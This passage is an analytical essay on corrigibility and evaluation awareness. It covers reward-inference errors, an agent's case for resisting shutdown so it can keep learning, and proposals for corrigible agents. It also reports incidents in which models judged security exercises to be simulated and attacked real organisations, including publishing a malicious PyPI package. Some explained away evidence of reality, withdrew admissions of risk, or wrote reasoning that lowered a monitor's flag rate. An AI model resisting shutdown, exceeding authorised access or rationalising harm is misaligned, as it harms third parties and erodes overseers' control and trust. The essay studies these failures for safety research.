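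Ignoring the prior had two other advantages. Milli and colleagues prove that an agent that ignores it will follow the human's first order if any agent that acts on an estimate of the weights would. Being wrong about how often the human errs also doesn't change this agent's choices, at least for the kind of error in their model, but it can change the ideal Bayesian agent's choices.

Carey's counterexample to this check is the agent that confuses two actions. It agrees with every order it thinks it has received, so it passes easily.

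### Misjudging what the human could have done

An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from a human's choice by misjudging which options the human was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging and miss a cheaper packet nearby with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

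Freedman and colleagues measured the effect in simulated grids where a human demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava. They varied which routes the human could choose and which ones the robot thought were available. The median loss was zero in every type of mismatch, because the robot's error was usually too small to change its behaviour. But losses were far larger than in the other types when the robot wrongly thought the human could take the best route and also didn't know about some routes the human could take.

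| Was the best route open to the human? | Did the human have routes the robot didn't know about? | Average loss | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | No | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Yes | 2.06 | 24.7 |

In all three rows, the robot also imagined routes that the human didn't have. In the worst case, the human picks the best of a few bad routes, and that route is the worst of those the robot thinks were available. The robot then infers the opposite of the truth, for example that the human wants to spend as long as possible in the lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming the human had many options is generally safer than assuming they had few. They also recommend that a robot fall back on some safe behaviour if the human does something the robot thought impossible.

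A reserve can help with this mistake too. In the peanut example, suppose the robot thinks that 1% of shoppers prefer the flashy packet, and that the rest buy it by mistake 1% of the time when they see both packets. If the robot is sure that the shopper saw both, a single purchase raises the probability of that preference to about 50%. If it reserves 5% for the shopper having missed the cheaper packet, the same purchase raises the probability to about 15%. Further purchases don't raise it much above 17% if a shopper who missed the cheaper packet once keeps missing it.

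The support agent could make the same error if a manager approved a refund without knowing that the agent could have repaired the customer's account. The agent would conclude that the manager prefers refunds to repairs, even though the manager never chose between them.

### Fully updated deference

Even an agent with the right options and features may stop deferring to humans once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to consult humans about that but not about whether to make paperclips.

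The argument also applies before the agent has finished learning. Suppose an agent considers three possible human goals equally likely, and no outcome serves more than one of them. Fully achieving the real goal is worth 100. The agent compares three plans:

- Acting now on its best guess is worth 33, because the guess has a one in three chance of being right.
- Shutting down and leaving humans to pursue their own goal with weaker tools is worth, say, 50.
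- Staying on, studying humans until it knows their goal, and then pursuing that goal is worth, say, 95.

If the agent had only the first two plans, it would accept shutdown. The third plan gives it a reason to resist shutdown now, because it expects to know the goal later. Because it is uncertain, it wants information from humans, but it can get that information without letting them stop it.

Defenders of this approach reply that if the humans' real goal is one of the three, the agent is right to resist shutdown, because the humans will get 95 instead of 50 by their own standards. On this view, resistance does harm only if the agent's prior excludes the real goal or its model of humans is wrong, so the underlying problem is misspecification. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* draws the same conclusion and adds that irrational humans cause little trouble if the agent knows exactly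 how they are irrational.

Critics can accept all of this and still think the objection succeeds, because developers want an off switch mainly for cases where they got the prior or the model of humans wrong, and the agent's uncertainty doesn't protect them then. Some people who favour uncertain agents answer that full updating may be a long way off, and that researchers could keep improving the models of humans in the meantime. Another suggestion is to have a system learn human preferences before it can act on them, so that people can inspect what it has learned.

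A reserve can change the agent's choice only if it covers the right hypothesis. Adding a fourth goal to the list does little, because the agent will expect to learn whether that goal is right too. The developer would have to reserve probability for the hypothesis that the agent will settle on a worthless goal no matter how much it studies humans. Under that hypothesis, staying on is worth 0 and shutting down is still worth 50, so the agent prefers shutdown if it gives the hypothesis a probability above about 47%.

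A reserve of 1% is far below that level, so the agent normally keeps working. Suppose humans would certainly order a shutdown if the agent's learning were going to fail, and would mistakenly order one 1% of the time otherwise. The order multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability from 1% to just over 50%, so the agent shuts down.

Such a hypothesis is hard to write for a real agent. An agent that takes the shutdown order into account will normally trust its revised beliefs about the goal, just as it trusted the earlier ones. The reserved hypothesis has to imply that those revised beliefs will be wrong too, and that shutting down is better than any further study. Yudkowsky thought this might require a new idea about how an agent can represent flaws in its own reasoning.

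In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) writes that an agent uncertain of its goal prefers to leave humans able to overrule it, provided it is well calibrated and the humans are fairly rational. According to Clark, an agent that treats its goal as settled sees that ability only as a risk that somebody will stop it.

In Clark's definition, a settled agent is also sure that it is pursuing its goal competently. An agent that is certain of its reward function could therefore still value oversight if it thought humans might catch its mistakes in carrying out the task. Developers can reserve probability for this second hypothesis, that the agent is making such mistakes. For instance, the support agent might never doubt that it should close tickets, but still let a manager stop it if it gave some probability to having misread the refund rules.

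Clark also argues that giving an agent a correct goal isn't enough to protect oversight. An agent that cares about everyone's welfare has no reason to kill the people who can overrule it, but it might manipulate them, because they are a small share of the population and harming them has little effect on total welfare.

### Accepting correction without a correct prior

Carey proposed a shutdown mechanism that would not depend on the agent's beliefs. A small module, simple enough for developers to verify, would watch for shutdown commands and override the agent's actions. The rest of the agent would need a small incentive to keep the module, and none to remove or avoid it, even if its reward function, prior and list of actions all contained errors. Three later proposals pursue the same aim by changing the agent's goals. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts shutdown and correction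 without trying to prevent or cause them.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five separate ones. In order of priority, they reward the agent for:

1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The weights are far enough apart that the agent loses more by acting without approval than it could gain from honesty, caution and the task combined. The task reward is capped because a sufficiently valuable task could otherwise outweigh everything else. In a one-round off-switch game, Nayebi proves that waiting is the best policy, whatever the agent believes about the value of its action and however unreliable the human is. A sign error in the task reward like Carey's would not make this agent skip approval.

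In practice, an agent would have to learn these rewards from data. Nayebi proves that if the errors in the learned rewards and in the agent's planning are small, the probability of failure is also small. For the one-round game, the bound on this probability depends on the largest error in any situation, so good average accuracy is not enough. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee good results, because an agent that always waits for approval can still do harm if the human approves a bad plan.

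Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. Such an agent compares plans as if the time of shutdown were fixed, and ignores how each plan changes the probability of being shut down. Suppose a run is worth 10 if shutdown comes early and 100 if it comes late. Resisting shutdown lowers the value by 1 either way, but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 50% to 99%. An ordinary agent resists, because this raises its expected value from 55 to about 98. Thornley's agent compares 9 with 10 and 99 with 100, finds resistance worse in both cases, and doesn't resist.

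Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed, which can lower its performance and make it less corrigible. Hudson's own method, which he revised in August 2026, converts nearly any goal into one that accepts changes:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown. It then has no reason to pay for another way of preventing updates.
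2. For each action, estimate how well the original goal would do if the agent took that action and refused updates.
3. Reward the agent with that estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it actually refuses. Give it no other reward, so that it has no stake in what happens later.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

Hudson's example is an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown signal. It can first detour to press a button that disables the signal. In the following table, reaching the target adds 10 to the agent's total, the detour subtracts 2, the signal comes half the time, and the bonus is 0.1. The numbers are made up to fit the example.

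| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The original agent refuses shutdown, and if its developers forbid refusal, it presses the button. After the change, its best plan is to go straight to the target and accept shutdown on the way. Hudson proves that, until somebody sends an update, the changed agent serves the original goal as well as the original agent does. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has.

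Hudson also trained agents in two simulated grids. In the first, the agent was supposed to accept shutdown from an authorised tile but disable an unauthorised one. His method usually produced this behaviour, while standard training, rewards for accepting updates, and a rule that forced agents to accept them almost never did. In the second, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that changed which fruit they picked. Hudson's method came closest to the intended behaviour, but a large reward for accepting updates did about as well.

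The method doesn't need a correct reward function or a correct prior. If Carey's faulty agent had the changed goal, it would still start on the risky action, but it would stop when told to. The method would fail in Carey's last game, though, where going around the button brings a trivial benefit. The method removes the agent's reason to sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown, but the agent will still avoid shutdown if doing so happens to benefit it more. Hudson therefore advises developers to make sure that interfering with the update channel always leaves the agent worse off.

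An agent that accepts updates may also fail to notice that it needs one. A support agent with the changed goal would let its developers replace its reward function, but until they did, it would keep closing tickets early, because a manager's objection is not an update. Hudson's method works on nearly any goal, so developers could apply it to an agent that also reserves probability for its reward function being wrong. That agent could start to doubt the function after a few objections, and would accept a new one even if it had no doubts.

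## The hypothesis of being in a test

An agent that doubts its reward function can still do harm if it is certain that nothing it does has real effects. Developers test AI agents on staged tasks, so an agent has two hypotheses to consider in every task, "this is a test" and "this is real". It can go wrong by ruling out either one.

Ruling out the hypothesis "this is a test" rarely hurts anyone, and a developer may welcome the mistake because the agent will behave in the test as it would in real use. The mistake causes problems when a test calls for something that would be wrong in reality. For example, an agent certain that it isn't being tested may refuse to break into a practice machine that a security team built for it, and the team will then underestimate the agent's abilities.

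If the agent rules out "this is real", the harm falls on real customers and on strangers who never agreed to be involved. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it expects its actions there to have no consequences. Some people have welcomed this mistake too, because they assume that agents behave better in tests and that an agent that always suspects a test will therefore always behave well.

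### Realistic tests and the prior

A test that looks exactly like real work gives the agent no evidence either way, so its belief depends entirely on its prior. A reasonable prior is the share of similar tasks that are real, which can be low for the tasks that matter most. Suppose one in 1,000 of the support agent's tasks is staged. In half of the staged tasks, the developer has planted a chance to take money unnoticed, while such a chance arises in only one in 10,000 real tasks. When the agent finds one, the odds that it is in a test are about 5 to 1, even if each staged task is a flawless copy of a real one. An agent that reasons correctly may therefore assign only a 17% probability to the task being real, in a situation where a wrong action would do serious damage. The developer could prevent this by planting such chances only as often as they arise in real tasks, but would then need about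 10,000 staged tasks to see the agent face one.

Training may further lower the probability that a model assigns to its situation being real. In an assessment of several security incidents, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, notes that many of its training environments are simulations and suggests that its models may therefore tend to conclude that they are in a simulation when they are unsure.

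### When an agent should hold back

Suppose an action gains g if the task is a test and loses L if it is real, while holding back is worth 0 either way. If r is the agent's probability for "real", the expected value of acting is

(1 − r)g − rL

The agent should hold back when this is negative, which happens when

r > g / (g + L)

| Loss in reality compared with gain in a test | Hold back if the probability of "real" is above | Bits of evidence for "test" needed before acting, from even odds |
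| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 0 |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 0.99% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 0.10% | 10.0 |
| 1 million times | 0.0001% | 19.9 |

An agent can therefore be almost sure that it is in a test and still have good reason to hold back. If L is 1,000 times g, it should act only when it is more than 99.9% sure.

Sometimes doing nothing is the risky choice. If a customer reports that a battery is on fire, the agent should weigh the consequences of ignoring the report, which would save a little effort if the customer is invented but could lead to a death if the customer is real.

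Reserving some probability for "real" guards against rash actions because the agent weights the loss L by that probability. If the probability is zero, the expected loss is also zero, so the agent will take the action for any positive gain g, however large L is.

A small probability reserved for "real" can also fall too low to stop the agent from acting. An agent that starts with 1% on "real" and faces a loss L that is 1,000 times the gain g needs only 3.3 bits of evidence for "test" before it acts. One clue about ten times as common in tests as in real work would be enough. A floor above g/(g + L) would keep the agent from acting, but it would also let anyone block the agent by describing a large enough disaster, as in Pascal's mugging.

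The rule depends on the agent's estimates of g and L as well as r. An agent that badly underestimates the damage will act too readily even if it is well calibrated about whether it is in a test.

### Gemini 3 and the date

In November 2025, the day before Google released its Gemini 3 model, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025), the model kept replying that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images, it replied that he had made them with generative AI, and it listed supposed signs of fakery in genuine Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. After he turned it on, the model searched and accepted the date.

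The model's training data ended in 2024, and the model assumed it was still 2024. This is a poor prior for any language model, because developers release models months after the training data ends and people keep using them long after that. A model should expect the current date to be later than any date its training data covers.

The articles didn't convince the model that it was 2025 because it assigned a higher probability to being tricked. If a trickster with good tools would produce the same articles, seeing them barely changes the relative odds of the two explanations. Search results were stronger evidence because Karpathy could not easily have forged them.

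*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary editing work. When Gemini 3 was asked to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI, it treated the newsletter as fiction in its summarised reasoning, partly because the system prompt gave a date in November 2025.

Searching did not always correct the model. In one user's records from February 2026, the model looked up current news and then, in its reasoning, described the results as satire or a simulated future. In one case it took the date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. It still gave a sensible answer nearly every time, so the odd reasoning mostly wasted time. But an agent that treats search results as part of the test can't use them to correct itself, as the model did in Karpathy's experiment.

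### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li and colleagues measured it by showing 12 models records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which kind each was. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models in the study.

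These scores correspond to little evidence. If a model's scores for tests and for real records follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 means that a test supplies about 0.7 bits of evidence in favour of "test" on average, and an AUROC of 0.89 means about 2.2 bits. An agent that starts at even odds and faces a loss 1,000 times the gain needs 10 bits before it should act. Even with the higher score, only about one test in 1,100 would supply that much.

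Models also raise many false alarms when asked directly whether they are in a test. In a separate comparison by Li and colleagues, six models answered questions about real coding sessions and called the sessions tests in about half of their answers. AUROC doesn't measure these false alarms, because it depends only on whether tests score higher than real records. Asking the question may have led the models to suspect a test, so the rate of unprompted false alarms could be much lower.

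The results also depend on how researchers ask. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes did little better than chance for another, and using the same set for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. All the models were less inclined to call a session a test if a Claude model had produced it.

### Writing, believing and acting

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, and in either case it may not act on the idea. A model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers or acts, is the easiest thing to observe. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in which Apollo Research, a testing organisation, looked for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, in which such statements rose from 20%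 to 80% during training.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Li and colleagues, models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes awareness that a model states in its reasoning from awareness that researchers can find only in its internal activity. Simple classifiers trained on that activity can tell tests from real use. This doesn't show what the model believes, because activity that differs between the two settings may not affect its decisions.

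The evidence on behaviour is mixed. The same paper cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test refused more requests and got better safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its willingness to comply with harmful requests. These experiments are better evidence that awareness can change behaviour. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap above 1%, and another study in which stated awareness had little effect.

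The effect probably depends on what the model stands to gain. A model that has no reason to behave differently in a test can recognise one and still behave as usual.

### Attacks on real targets

In 2026, several models attacked real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

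In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. When automated scanners installed the package, the model assumed they were a scripted part of the exercise.

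Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies labelled 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

Part of this difference may be legitimate. The copies had not read the prompt saying that there was no internet access. Anthropic also noted in its first report that exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that it is real. But a low prior for "real" should only make the agent need more evidence, not lead it to count signs of reality as signs of a simulation, as the model repeatedly did.

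Mythos 5's written answers did not quite rule out that its target was real. When researchers paused a replay and asked for the probability, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2% at most. It also argued that its next step, registering a throwaway account, was not itself the harmful act.

By the rule above, an agent that assigns a 5% probability to its situation being real should avoid any action whose loss in reality is more than 19 times its gain in a test. The limit is 49 times at 2% and 99 times at 1%. Releasing malicious software to the public is surely more than 99 times as bad as solving one exercise is good, so even a 1% reserve would have stopped the attack if the agent had used it in its decisions. In other replays where the model admitted some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It then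 withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time.

Anthropic tested whether the model's stated beliefs affected its actions by editing the record of the run and letting the model continue. When stronger signs of a real system were added just before the model committed to the attack, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in roughly 45% of runs, about the same as before. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

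An internal research model responded more consistently to what it had written about its situation. During another exercise, it broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped once it recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This rose to 100% when Anthropic added to the model's reasoning a statement that the company was real, and fell to zero when it added one that the internet was simulated.

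The models' beliefs are harder to establish. Anthropic first reported that both models believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what they wrote. Tools that translate internal activity into text showed signs of "this is real" in 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because these tools can produce false explanations.

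A model's written reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, but about 50% when it couldn't see the reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites AISI's account of agents that repeatedly explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people. According to DHInsights, one agent concluded that it was probably on the real internet and continued anyway. AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

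It is hard to test whether newer models have improved, because they may also conclude that they are in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their lower rates are encouraging, but we can't tell from this test how often they would reach the same conclusion on the real internet.

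### Written policies and training

A developer can tell an agent how to act when it is unsure whether a task is real. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave, and says it plays a crucial role in training. It asks Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. An agent that followed this would not disable a human check merely because it was sure the task was staged.

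Askell and colleagues prefer good judgement to fixed rules for most decisions, but make an exception where mistakes are very damaging or individual judgement may not be reliable enough. Based on the incidents, I think deciding whether a task is real meets both conditions, at least for actions that could do serious harm.

The crudest rule is to act as if every task were real, which means setting r to 1. The support agent would lose very little by following it, since it has no good reason to take money in a test either. The rule wouldn't work for a security exercise, where the agent is supposed to attack something. It would work better there for the developer to list the systems that the agent may attack, and for the agent to leave everything else alone whether or not it looks real.

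In another incident that supports this approach, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. When researchers asked about the company during replays, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time that its own access to the system was authorised. On average, it gave a 25% probability to the company being real and unrelated to the exercise. At that probability, it should have held back if the loss was more than three times the gain.

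Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often Opus 4.7 accessed the company's systems in replays (from 69% to 67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

However, instructions can become less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since the reminder.

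Training may have a more lasting effect. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on a wider set of tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and the model earned a reward only for accepting this. Anthropic then scored how much each model bent its reasoning to justify what it wanted to do, from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The version with the extra tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the earlier version that both were trained from. The experiment changed the training tasks but not the constitution, so it doesn't measure how much the constitution contributes.

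Developers can also make it easier for an agent to give up. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a command that let it end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In replays starting when the model discovered that its original target had gone offline, it used the command within four turns every time. In replays starting later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns 40% of the time. In the rule, permission to stop reduces g, the advantage of continuing in a test, so a smaller probability of "real" is enough to make the agent hold back.
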